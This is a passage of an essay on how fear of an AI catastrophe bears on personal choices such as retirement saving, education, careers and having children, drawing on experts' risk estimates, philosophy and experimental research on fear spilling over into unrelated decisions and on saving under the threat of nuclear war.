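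Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the chance of a catastrophe or extinction at 15% over the next several decades, but he is saving *more* because he thinks superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs. The model can explain this too, if y includes earnings later in life. If he once expected those earnings to be worth 40% of W and saw no risk of catastrophe, he would have saved 30% of W. If he now expects no such earnings and has an 85% chance of surviving, he should save 46%, because losing the earnings raises his saving by more than the risk of dying lowers it.

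Gleave has put about half his portfolio into companies that should gain from AI, such as the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix, and kept the rest in global index funds. The shares should do well in a future where he loses his job, and if he is wrong about AI, he expects to have years of pay to make up the loss. A commenter on the forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* agrees that savings matter more to someone whose job is about to disappear, but suspects that being able to change jobs quickly matters even more.

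His approach raises a moral problem that the model leaves out, since an investment can help a person's pension while increasing the danger that prompted it. Yampolskiy refuses to invest directly in laboratories that develop advanced AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz advises against buying shares in any AI company that might be short of money, because investment speeds up the technology.

Mowshowitz puts the risk at about 70% during his lifetime, most of it in the next two to twenty years, but still plans for retirement much as he otherwise would. A 30% chance of reaching retirement would justify saving 23% of W with logarithmic value and 40% with the stronger dread of poverty, compared with 50% if there were no risk. He says saving gives him and his family security, which fits the higher figure. The higher figure also fits his earlier advice to save most, but not all, of what you would save in a normal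 world.

David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, thinks extinction is more than 50% likely, possibly within five years, and spends no time planning his retirement. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving each five-year period for thirty years, he would have a 1 in 64 chance of reaching retirement and, under the model, would save less than 2% of W. But in an interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he made his estimate conditional on governments not changing course. He works full time on getting them to change, and the more he expects to succeed, the more reason he has to save.

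The sixth expert, the former Google DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch, has not changed his financial plans. He thinks an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years if companies and governments don't take precautions. Such a disaster would be much less severe than an AI catastrophe, and savings would be more useful during it than before it. He also thinks extinction is possible, but that people can still prevent it.

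As Business Insider itself warned, we can't infer how researchers in general behave from six people chosen for their views on AI safety. Headlines have exaggerated how many have stopped saving for retirement. Tangermann names two people in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Soares had stopped saving, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told The Atlantic only that he didn't expect humanity to be around by the time he retired.

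Elon Musk has also said that people may not need retirement savings, because he expects AI to make everyone so rich that money stops mattering. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, replied that there is no guarantee everybody would get a share. A person who gives some weight to both Soares and Musk has two reasons to save less, but she also has a reason to save more, since AI could make other people rich and leave her without a job.

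### Do people who save really believe it?

A computer science professor told a festival audience that AI was 99% likely to wipe out humanity in about ten years. The psychologist Paul Bloom then asked him whether he was saving for retirement. The professor dodged the question, and Bloom suspected that the professor's views made no difference to how he lived. *You can't really bet on doom*, which tells this story, adds that the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who expect doom to back their predictions with money.

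The challenge has some force against the professor. With a 1% chance of reaching retirement, he should save about 1% of W, or 18% if he dreads poverty more strongly, so a normal rate of saving would need another explanation. The challenge has almost no force against someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate, because she should still save more than four fifths of what she would otherwise.

One reply to the post goes too far the other way, toward saving. According to the reply, if the universe has a 95% chance of disappearing overnight, you should plan for the 5% chance that it doesn't, because you would then want your savings. That works for one night, because there is little anyone could buy before morning. Over thirty years, planning for the unlikely case means giving up a great deal in the likely one. In the logarithmic model, a 5% chance of survival justifies saving just under 5% of W.

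Betting on a catastrophe is also difficult because an investor who expects one in 2029 and bets against the stock market can lose everything if it comes in 2032. Even if the date were right, the investor couldn't spend the winnings. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this second problem by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking for someone who thinks humanity has less than a 50% chance of surviving until then.

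People can also save out of conformity. The post's author thinks this explains most of the ordinary financial behaviour of people with extraordinary beliefs, since someone who empties her pension to build a bunker will find it harder to persuade policymakers. Conformity can also discourage saving. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Londoner recalls meeting an AI alignment researcher in 2022 who said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension. They may have been copying one another, though each may have reached that decision independently.

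### Degrees and careers

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

Suppose she had two years of her degree left. Even at Soares's rate, she had an 87% chance of being alive to graduate. But most of a degree's financial benefit comes long after graduation, so her expected working years matter more. Out of a forty-year career, she could expect about 32 years at Hubinger's rate and 12 at Soares's. Suppose also, using invented amounts and ignoring interest, that finishing would cost her $100,000 in fees and lost pay and raise her income by $10,000 a year. She could then expect to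 earn about $320,000 more at Hubinger's rate and $120,000 more at Soares's. This suggests that a degree can be worth finishing even for someone who thinks the world will probably end in the middle of her career.

Blair may have had a better reason to leave. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. If her work there lowers the risk, its value depends on whether the danger is real, so her estimate of the danger is relevant. She would also have to consider whether she could do anything now that she couldn't do better in two years with a degree, and whether the delay matters. It might matter to someone who thinks the decisive period is about to begin.

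Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, every year at university is a year taken from a short career. This argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. In 2025 he thought AGI was perhaps four years away, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that it was extremely unlikely within five. The rapid progress that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 makes Marcus's confidence harder to share, but fast progress alone doesn't justify leaving university. Leaving early makes sense only if a student can get well-paid work without the degree and the degree wouldn't protect her when AI starts to replace people.

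Long training is the part of a career decision most exposed to AI risk. Someone choosing between nursing and surgery should count surgery's longer training against it a little more heavily, though at Hubinger's rate this adjustment would rarely reverse a strong preference. Mowshowitz suggests taking AI into account when choosing a new career but not leaving a job over it yet.

Quitting in protest is harder to undo than most career choices. A day or two before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he contacted Soares, who advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead, which would have left him free to resign later. Soares now says he is glad Coxon ignored the advice, because the post reached so many people. But few people who resign can count on an audience of that size.

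### Whether to have children

Krueger has decided not to have children, and the reports of his interview attribute this to his fears about AI. The decision clearly passes the test, because a catastrophe would cut a child's life short. If the annual risk is constant, the chance of a catastrophe before a baby born today turns eighteen is about 1% based on the 2023 survey's median for the next century, 17% based on Hubinger's estimate and 71% based on Soares's.

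But these figures don't measure how bad it would be to have a child who dies young. Mowshowitz would much rather exist for a while than never exist, and thinks children make the world better even if it then ends. Other people deny that anyone benefits from being born, since no one misses out if a child is never conceived. On their view, an early death is a reason not to have the child, but the good years before it are not a reason to have the child. Two couples could therefore accept the 17% figure and decide differently without either being wrong about AI.

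History offers some support for having children despite the fear. In most periods, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, and few people now think their parents were wrong to have them. But those parents had little reliable contraception and often needed children to work and to look after them in old age, so what they did is a poor guide to what they would have chosen. Their surviving children could also expect to have children of their own, whereas an AI catastrophe would leave no survivors, or leave them with no say in their future.

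Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, says she is "actively not excited" about people shelving romantic and reproductive goals for the sake of AI risk, though she admits this is probably her hardest opinion to justify. She worries that people who set aside what they most want may damage their ability to care about anything, including the danger. That is a reason for someone who wants children not to give up on having them lightly. It doesn't apply to someone who never wanted them much, and the reports don't say how much Krueger wanted them.

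Having a child is irreversible, and putting it off can become irreversible too. A woman of 28 who waits two years to see how AI develops will probably lose little, but a woman of 41 who does the same may lose her chance to have a child, and she should weigh that risk. At either age, waiting for news about AI is useful only if something she is likely to learn in those two years would change her mind.

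### Projects that need a future

Some activities could lose their point even for people who die before the catastrophe. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks his readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Their lives would be no shorter, but he expects them to be profoundly dismayed. In a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile, so the people alive today are the last.

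Scheffler argues that much of what we do depends on other people living after us, which he calls the collective afterlife. The clearest cases are projects that may take longer than a lifetime to succeed, such as finding a cure for cancer. There would be little reason to look for one if nobody would be left to use it. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* also lists political activism, building institutions and protecting the environment, and adds that Scheffler thinks even art, philosophy and the pleasures of food and sex might suffer. He concludes that, in this respect, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival after death would.

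Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* depends on his prediction that "apathy, anomie, and despair" would spread through a world without children. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that his conclusion follows only if this prediction is accurate. People might instead drop the projects that had lost their point and put more into those that still mattered, such as friendship, music and looking after the last generation. They could have good reason to mourn the loss of humanity's future and still live well.

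Humanity will end some day whatever happens with AI. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the lectures in *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review, compares a life that gets its value from later generations to a stake in a Ponzi scheme, which collapses when no new investors arrive. If everything we do needed successors to matter, the last generation's lives would be worthless, then so would those of the generation before, and so on back to ours. More plausibly, some projects need a future long enough to finish them and others need none.

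The test for relevant decisions concerns the difference between options, so Scheffler's argument does not undermine it. If he is right that nearly everything is worth less when humanity may end, then nearly every decision has a payoff that depends on an AI catastrophe, including whether the pharmacist's son should go climbing. But if the threat reduced the value of climbing and swimming by a tenth each, he would have no reason to switch from one to the other, or to think the ropes less safe.

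The fear should change the balance between projects that need a long future and projects that don't. A doctor choosing between treating patients and looking for a cure that will take twenty years should give the cure about 81% of its normal weight if she accepts Hubinger's estimate. That could tip a close decision, but it doesn't justify a devoted researcher giving up on her work. If she feels that the work has become pointless, she is treating a one in five chance of catastrophe as a certainty. This is an easy mistake to make when reasoning from Scheffler's two scenarios, because the end is certain in both.

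### Choices that can be undone

When the probability is this uncertain, there is some reason to prefer reversible choices. Saving for retirement is easier to reverse than it looks, at least in the United States. Mowshowitz points out that emptying a retirement account early takes about a week and costs 10% of the money, plus the tax due on it. Jeff Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) argues that people who expect AI to change everything often make a mistake by keeping their money in ordinary accounts, because retirement savings have better legal protection and can be used before retirement in several ways. But in Britain, most people can't withdraw from a private pension until their mid-fifties.

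The option to withdraw is valuable only if the catastrophe gives some warning. Soares thinks an escaped AI would move faster than the one in his book, which waits before releasing a virus, so the pharmacist might not have time to spend her pension. Still, if she saves too much because she underestimates the danger, she may be able to correct the mistake later, whereas if she saves nothing for twenty years and no catastrophe comes, she can't recover the lost growth.

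Except for a mortgage, Mowshowitz advises against borrowing heavily in the hope that the world will end before the debt is due. Someone who will owe money in 2033 and intends to repay it if still alive has to start preparing now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend. Even someone nearly certain of a catastrophe by 2050 faces many years in which the lender could demand repayment.

Salamon suggests deciding how much of normal life to suspend in an emergency by considering how long it will last and how well you understand what would help. If you have five hours to deal with something, skipping sleep may help, but over a year you will get more done by sleeping. In 2022 she thought the most dangerous period for AI could come within a couple of years or more than thirty years later, and people can't go without sleep for that long. On the second point, a family about to lose its home knows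 it needs the mortgage payment, so a few months of miserable overtime may be worth it. Few people know what would make AI safe, so health, friends, skills and free attention are more likely to be useful than whatever a person would trade them for.

She suggests that a healthy response to the danger builds up a person's abilities, while a harmful one uses them up. Among people who would all say they are taking AI seriously, some find courage, make friends now instead of later and try work that might teach them something. Others live on stimulants and say they have no time for exercise.

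Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion for people who are tempted to enjoy themselves while they can. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month, but over years it becomes empty and you come to dread the future you neglected. He recommends moving the things you most want to do a little earlier. The pharmacist might take the trip to Japan at 45 instead of 65. That would be a pleasant way to respond to a 10% risk, and she would lose little if she turned out to be wrong.

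She also has to decide what to tell her son. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war, but he thinks telling a child that they may not grow up does no good. If her son asks, she can answer honestly and then take him climbing.

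## Does fear of one thing alter decisions about unrelated things?

The pharmacist might be less willing to let her son go to the climbing wall in the week she reads the news story, even though no AI system affects the ropes there. Psychologists and economists have tested for this kind of spillover for about forty years. They frighten a randomly chosen group of people, leave the others calm, and then offer everyone a choice unrelated to the fright. If the frightened people choose differently on average, something about the frightening experience is probably the cause.

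Experiments may frighten people with a film clip, a news item, the threat of an electric shock or their own memory of something terrifying. The decision they face is usually about a gamble, which makes caution easy to measure. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of winning £12 and would accept no less than £4.50 to give it up. Economists call the £4.50 her certainty equivalent. The gamble is worth £6 on average, so her risk premium, the amount she gives up to avoid the risk, is £1.50. If fear makes people more cautious, their certainty equivalents should fall and their risk premiums should rise.

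### How fear might spread

Fear could change a choice by making other bad outcomes seem more likely, as unhappy news stories did in Johnson and Tversky's experiment. It could also lower a person's sense of control, so that the pharmacist doubts whether her son would cope if he slipped. Or it could make her less willing to take risks, so that the possibility of a fall bothers her more even though she thinks it no more likely than before.

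A model used by van Well, O’Doherty and van Winden (2019), in *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, separates some of these possibilities. It gives the value of a gamble as:

w(p) × x^α

Here p is the chance of winning, x is the prize, w(p) is the weight the person gives to that chance, and α measures how quickly money gains value as the amount grows. On the same scale, a sure sum s is worth s^α. Pessimism lowers w(p). A lower α reduces the value of a big prize relative to a smaller sure sum, which is one way of being less willing to take risks. But if fear only makes a person feel worse by the same amount whichever option she picks, it doesn't change her choice.

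Gambles are a poor test of the sense of control, since people can't influence how a coin lands. Many everyday decisions depend on how well people think they can handle trouble, so laboratory gambles may miss some of fear's effect on unrelated choices.

### Why anger might have the opposite effect

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that different unpleasant emotions affect decisions in different ways. In their appraisal theory, each emotion comes with a judgement about the situation that caused it, and people tend to carry that judgement over to whatever they consider next. The theory describes emotions along six dimensions, of which certainty and control matter most here. A frightened person feels unsure what will happen and unable to control it, whereas an angry person feels sure of the facts and able to act on them. Fear should therefore make people cautious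 and pessimistic, while anger should make them bold and optimistic.

In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found this pattern both in people with fearful or angry temperaments and in people they had made afraid or angry for the experiment. Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

The theory has done less well in a large replication. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. Participants estimated their chances of events such as having a heart attack or getting a good job offer, and chose between safe and risky responses to an imaginary pandemic. Lu and colleagues reported that people with more fearful temperaments were less optimistic about their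 own futures (a correlation of −0.39), but that their fearfulness had almost no relation to how much risk they took in the pandemic question (−0.03).

The replication supports the idea that fear goes with higher estimates of other risks, but not that it changes people's taste for risk. Higher estimates would be enough to keep the pharmacist's son at home. However, Lu and colleagues measured fearful temperament rather than inducing fear. People with fearful temperaments may have worse health or less secure jobs than others, so some of their pessimism may be accurate. Lu and colleagues did not replicate the study in which Lerner and Keltner induced emotions, which is the closest to the pharmacist's situation.

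Lu and colleagues also ran their own test, on hope. Like fear, hope involves an uncertain outcome that is largely beyond the person's control, so under the theory hopeful people should share some of the pessimism of fearful ones. Instead, hopeful people were more optimistic. Whether an emotion feels good or bad seems to matter more than the theory implies.

If anger does make people bolder, news about AI could affect many readers' unrelated choices without changing the average much. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and a resignation like Jacob Coxon's may frighten some readers, making them more cautious, and infuriate others, making them bolder. An experimenter who looked only at the average might then see no spillover.

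### A horror film and a $10,000 gamble

The best-known experiment on fear and gambling grew out of a survey of 666 clients of an Italian bank. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compared the clients' answers before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, their average risk premium for a 50% chance of winning €10,000 rose from about €1,000 to €2,500. Clients who had lost no money became about as cautious as those who had, and pensioners with secure incomes became at least as cautious as people still at work. Guiso and colleagues suspected that frightening television news and the misfortunes of friends had changed how people felt about risk.

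To find out whether fear alone could have so large an effect, they recruited 249 students at Northwestern University in 2011. About half watched five minutes of the horror film *Hostel* showing a man being tortured in a dark basement. All the students then answered the bank's question about the gamble, in dollars. The risk premium was $672 (27%) higher among those who had watched the film. An earlier version of the paper, by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), reports the effect as a 27% fall in the gamble's value to the students. The percentages match because the other students' risk premium was about $2,500, and subtracting it from the gamble's expected value of $5,000 gives a value to them of about $2,500 as well.

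Guiso and colleagues asked some of the students how much they liked horror films. Among those who disliked them, the risk premium was $2,124 without the film and $3,256 with it. Among the rest, it was $2,435 without the film and $2,437 with it. This is good evidence that the students' emotional reactions mattered, because any effect of simply watching a five-minute video should have appeared in both groups.

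The experiment by Guiso and colleagues is weaker evidence that the emotion was fear. Torture is disgusting as well as frightening, and they don't mention showing the comparison group a calm film. They also left out 27 students who stopped the film within the first minute. They think this made the effect look smaller, because the most upset students had gone, but it also means that chance no longer fully determined who was in each group. Every student received $5 whatever they answered, so no money was at stake.

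None of the students had reason to think the torture was real. Philosophers disagree about whether fear of a fictional scene is real fear, but whatever the students felt apparently changed what they said about money. Tamar Gendler, who introduced the idea of alief, calls it "imaginative contagion" when merely imagining something affects people's behaviour in ways we would expect only if they believed it. If contagion explains the result, a vivid picture of an AI catastrophe could make the pharmacist more cautious about the climbing wall even when she thinks the catastrophe very unlikely. Her brother's arguments about the probability might then not help much.

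However, the experiment can't establish this, because the students heard screams and saw blood, which may upset people directly, regardless of what they imagine. A better test of contagion would present the same written story to some people as fact and to others as fiction.

### Does news have the same effect as a film?

Most people learn about AI risk from the news, so the most useful study for the pharmacist's case is one that used news footage. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, divided 186 students at the University of Nottingham into three groups. One watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef. Another watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor. Researchers often use this scene because it arouses fear and little else. The third group watched news and documentary footage from the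 1990s about BSE, or mad cow disease, which can cause a fatal brain disease in people who eat infected beef.

The students watched in a darkened room with headphones, then wrote about what they had seen. The BSE group described their feelings about the risk of catching a similar disease. Everyone then valued two gambles for a £12 prize, and one of their choices could determine their pay. For one gamble, they saw the experimenter put ten blue and ten red discs into a bag, so they knew they had a 50% chance of winning. For the other, they knew only that the bag held both colours.

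| Change in average value, compared with the reef film | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, all students | −£0.16 | −£0.42 |
| BSE footage, all students | −£0.48 | −£0.59 |
| *The Shining*, men | −£0.49 | −£0.76 |
| BSE footage, men | −£0.91 | −£1.18 |
| *The Shining*, women | +£0.04 | −£0.30 |
| BSE footage, women | −£0.10 | −£0.11 |

The *Shining* scene had no statistically significant effect on the students as a whole. The BSE footage clearly lowered the value placed on the gamble with unknown odds, but only among men. On these results, real news can affect unrelated choices at least as much as a standard horror clip, and the effect may be larger when people don't know the odds, as few parents do for an accident at a climbing wall.

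The finding about men needs more caution. Only about 24 men watched the reef film, and about as many watched the BSE footage. With groups that small, researchers are likely to detect only a very large effect, and any effect that reaches statistical significance is likely to be overestimated. The result also depends heavily on the men in the reef group, who valued the gambles about £1 higher than the women did. Men often take more risks than women in such experiments, but if these men happened to be unusually bold, the men in the BSE group would have looked cautious by comparison even if the footage had no effect on them.

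Fear doesn't seem to explain the effect of the news footage either. *The Shining* raised students' fear by 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8 and the BSE footage raised it by only 1.0, yet the footage had the larger effect on their choices. Men whose fear rose more did not value the gambles less. After *The Shining*, a loss of calm, pleasant feelings predicted men's caution better than fear did. After the BSE footage, none of the emotions that Masters and colleagues measured predicted it. People describe their feelings imprecisely, so fear could still have played some part.

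The students in the BSE study watched footage with headphones on and did a writing exercise, while the pharmacist only read one story over lunch, so the effect on her should be weaker. But BSE was already old news to the students, and she thinks the danger from AI is still to come, which might make the effect stronger.

### Shocks, crashes and failed replications

Fear might matter more if people feel it at the moment of choice. Van Well and colleagues taught students to associate one abstract picture with an uncomfortable electric shock and another with a light touch. The students then made 168 choices between a sure €10 and a gamble, with one of the pictures on the screen each time. They knew the shocks didn't depend on what they chose, and they received the outcome of one choice in cash. They came to dislike the shock picture, and their pupils widened more when they saw it during the training.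 But among the 28 students in the analysis, which picture was on the screen made almost no difference to how often they chose the sure €10.

The "exuberant risk taking" in the paper's title appeared only in a narrower comparison. Immediately after a light touch, students chose gambles with an expected value 11% higher when they saw the safe picture than when they saw the shock picture. In the model, α was 0.755 with the safe picture and 0.700 with the shock picture. At those values, someone who weighed probabilities accurately would need about a 44% chance of winning €30 to prefer the gamble to a sure €10 with the safe picture, and about 46% with the shock picture.

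This may mean that relief makes people bolder. If so, reassuring news about AI could also affect unrelated decisions. But the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, and the result would fall just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test.

Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, had some financial professionals think about a market crash and others about a boom. Those who thought about the crash were more fearful and took less risk. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, tried a similar experiment with students and found no effect on their investments. But the students showed no consistent emotional reaction either, so perhaps they weren't frightened enough.

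Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, tested that explanation in four online experiments with 1,939 people. In the first, participants imagined a crash or a boom and then decided how much of a small sum to invest. The crash scenario did not produce a strong emotional reaction, so the later experiments used different material to arouse more fear. Even when the new material changed people's feelings, it didn't significantly change how much risk they took. But people who felt better in general took more risk.

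These failures also weaken the case that fear alters unrelated decisions. A market crash is at least somewhat relevant to an investment, so an effect should have been easier to find here than with a fear that had nothing to do with money. However, participants in the first experiment could win only a few dollars, and people who take part online may not pay full attention.

By contrast, Conte, Levati and Nardi (2018) report in *Risk Preferences and the Role of Emotions* that fear made people less averse to risk, as did anger, sadness and joviality.

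### The average effect

With results this mixed, the average across many studies is more informative than any one of them. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined results from 9,544 people and found an overall correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution. That figure includes people with anxious temperaments and patients with anxiety disorders, who may differ from others in many ways. The average correlation was about 0.15 in experiments that made people afraid, and 0.08 in those that used film clips to do so.

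These effects are small. A correlation of 0.15 means roughly that a randomly chosen frightened person would be more cautious than a randomly chosen calm person 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear made no difference. For a correlation of 0.08, the figure is about 55%. Written scenarios, which are more like a news story, had a higher average correlation of 0.32, but that average comes from only four groups of participants, and the average for film clips comes from only three.

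The effects also varied widely. In a few studies, frightened people took significantly more risk. Wake and colleagues found no sign that studies which aroused more fear had larger effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more fear simply means more caution. Effects were larger when people could win real money or other tangible rewards, so careless answers to imaginary questions don't fully explain the small averages. Wake and colleagues also found little evidence that researchers had left failed studies unpublished.

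A separate meta-analysis of 28 experiments, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, found that the effect depended on which emotion people felt, and the differences partly matched the predictions of appraisal theory.

Fear has a larger effect on decisions about the thing people fear than on unrelated decisions. *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) combined eight experiments with 5,336 people. The experiments aroused the same emotions but varied whether the later questions were about the threat that had aroused them. When an emotion shifted both kinds of answer in the same direction, it had more influence on answers about the threat. Anger raised people's estimates of the risk they were angry about but lowered their estimates of other risks.

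The pharmacist's fear is therefore likely to affect her opinions about AI more than her decision about the climbing wall. An effect of this size would rarely change her mind if she would normally be happy to let her son go, but it might if she was already hesitating.

### Does it fade, and does it help to know the source?

Nobody knows how long spillover lasts, because researchers usually measure it within minutes. Guiso and colleagues say they can't tell how long the effect lasts. The Italian bank's clients were still unusually cautious in June 2009, nine months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but the crisis was still in the news, which may have kept them frightened. In the experiment with electric shocks, the only effect on choices appeared straight after a reminder, which suggests that spillover can fade quickly.

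According to appraisal theory, frightened people tend to see things fearfully until the problem that caused the fear has gone. A frightening film is over in two hours, but people may not know for decades whether AI is safe, so if the theory is right, fear of AI could affect other decisions for much longer. But it seems unlikely that anyone stays equally afraid for all that time. The pharmacist's fear will probably rise when she reads something alarming and then subside, and her caution about other things may do the same.

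People may be able to resist spillover if they know where their fear comes from. The pharmacist might feel uneasy when she pictures the climbing wall and assume the wall is the reason. Once she notices that she has felt uneasy since lunch, she has less reason to treat the feeling as a warning about the wall. Masters and colleagues cite earlier research in which putting a feeling into words reduced its effect, and a 2013 study in which people who were good at identifying the source of their emotions were less prone to spillover. They suggest that this might explain why the women in Nottingham were unaffected, since women tend to score higher on tests of emotional intelligence, but they didn't test the idea.

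The meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Fear's effect was no smaller when experimenters asked people how afraid they were before offering the gamble. But asking people how afraid they are is different from telling them why they are afraid. Studies of other ways to manage emotion conflict. In *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, people who reinterpreted an unrelated unpleasant feeling made less risky choices, although some earlier researchers had found the reverse.

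The pharmacist can try the method anyway, because it takes almost no effort. She can ask herself whether she has learned anything about the climbing wall since she last let her son go. If she hasn't, and she was happy with it then, her new reluctance probably has another cause.

### An experiment on fear of AI

None of these experiments made anyone afraid of an AI catastrophe. The study that compared fearful and hopeful warnings about AI came closer, but it measured people's views about AI itself. A direct test would have to combine that kind of warning with an unrelated choice.

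Researchers could randomly assign adults to read either a news story like the one about Evan Hubinger's estimate or an equally long story about a harmless use of AI, such as sorting apples. Both groups would think about AI, but only one would read about a catastrophe. Half of each group would also read a short note saying that news stories can leave people uneasy and that this feeling has no bearing on the next task. Readers of the harmless story need the note too, because being told about unease might change how people choose.

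Everyone would then value two gambles, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, and receive real money for one of their choices. The researchers should pay the winnings the same day, so that their value doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe happens first. They could also ask participants to estimate an everyday risk, such as injury at a climbing wall, to see whether fear had changed their beliefs or only their taste for risk.

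Asking participants about their fear may weaken its effect, so the researchers could ask half of them before the gambles and half afterwards. They should also ask about anger, in case its effect cancels out that of fear. A week later, all participants would report their feelings again and value new gambles, since they might repeat their earlier answers if offered the same ones.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, researchers need about this many people in each:

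n = 15.7 / d²

Testing whether the note removes the effect takes twice as many, because the researchers must compare the difference with the note to the difference without it. The table uses two of the average correlations from Wake and colleagues.

| Assumed correlation | Difference (d) | People per group to detect spillover | People per group to detect that the note removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
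| 0.15, the average when experimenters aroused fear | 0.30 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.08, the average for film clips | 0.16 | 615 | 1,230 |

The full experiment, with four groups, would need about 1,400 to 4,900 people in total. The Nottingham study had about 60 in each group. The researchers should also publish their plan in advance, including whether they will analyse men and women separately, so that readers can tell whether they chose that comparison before seeing the results.

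Researchers could test Gendler's idea by adding a group that reads the frightening story as the plot of an upcoming film. If those readers became just as cautious about the gambles as readers who believed the story, imagining a catastrophe would be enough to cause spillover. If the story made only its believers more cautious, the pharmacist's brother might help her by showing her good evidence that the danger is small.

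## Does expecting the end of the world change how people save and plan?

Researchers can frighten people for a few minutes in an experiment, but they can't make a randomly chosen group expect the end of the world. The closest evidence we have on how expecting an AI catastrophe might change ordinary plans includes how people used their money when they expected other catastrophes. In the early 1980s, about half of Americans thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. In 2011, the followers of a Californian radio preacher expected divine judgement on a particular Saturday in May.

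### Nuclear war and American saving

The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that the threat of nuclear war made Americans save less. He reasoned that money put aside for old age is worth less to people who may not live to spend it. A nuclear war would also kill people's heirs and destroy factories, so the threat of one gives people less reason to leave a bequest or build a factory.

Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, compared the Doomsday Clock with the share of income that American households and companies saved each year from 1948 to 1979, allowing for changes in income, wealth and unemployment. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed the clock since 1947, and its editors move the hands towards midnight when they think the danger has grown. Slemrod used the clock because no pollster had asked Americans the same question about nuclear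 war throughout the post-war period.

Each minute closer to midnight on the clock was associated with a saving rate about 0.17 percentage points lower. The clock ranged from twelve minutes to midnight in the calmest years to two in the most dangerous, which corresponds to a difference of 1.7 points, or about a sixth of Americans' average saving rate of 10.2%. To check whether people could reasonably respond that much, Slemrod calculated how far saving should fall if the chance of nuclear annihilation within thirty years rose by ten percentage points. His answer was 0.8 to 3.1 points, depending on how willing people are to move spending from one stage of life to another.

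The size of the effect is believable, but the evidence is weak. The clock changed only eight times in those 32 years, so Slemrod was comparing only a few periods. The clock stood far from midnight in the mid-1960s, when saving was high, and anything else that set those years apart could have produced the same pattern. The clock also reflected the opinion of a magazine's editors, who may have been more or less worried than the public.

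The 1970s also fit badly, because the clock showed less danger than in the 1950s but Americans saved no more. To address this, Slemrod combined the clock with the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and the combined index tracked saving more closely. But the arsenal grew greatly over the period, so the index may have picked up some other long-term change that reduced saving. Most of his estimates held up when he also allowed for the share of middle-aged people, taxes on company profits and military spending. Slemrod (1986) added an index of press coverage in a later version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, and got similar results, but he still didn't regard the tests as conclusive.

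### The comparison of twenty countries

Comparing countries avoids the problem with the clock, because pollsters can ask the public directly. In the 1980s Gallup asked people in many countries to rate, from 0 to 10, the chance of a world war within ten years. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared the share who chose 5 or more with average net private saving from 1981 to 1984 in twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

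The United States had the largest share of people expecting war (54.5%) and one of the lowest saving rates (9.6%). Greece had the smallest share (18.2%) and a saving rate of 18.9%. On average, saving rates were 2.5 points lower where the share expecting war was ten points higher. The difference grew to 4.1 points once Slemrod allowed for income growth, the numbers of old and young people, the generosity of state pensions and how many men over 65 still worked.

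The 4.1-point fall in national saving is too large to take at face value. The average country in the sample saved about 15% of its income, so if a tenth of the population came to expect war and stopped saving completely, national saving would fall by only about 1.5 points. For it to fall by 4.1 points, each of those people would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income, going from saving 15% to spending 26% more than they earned.

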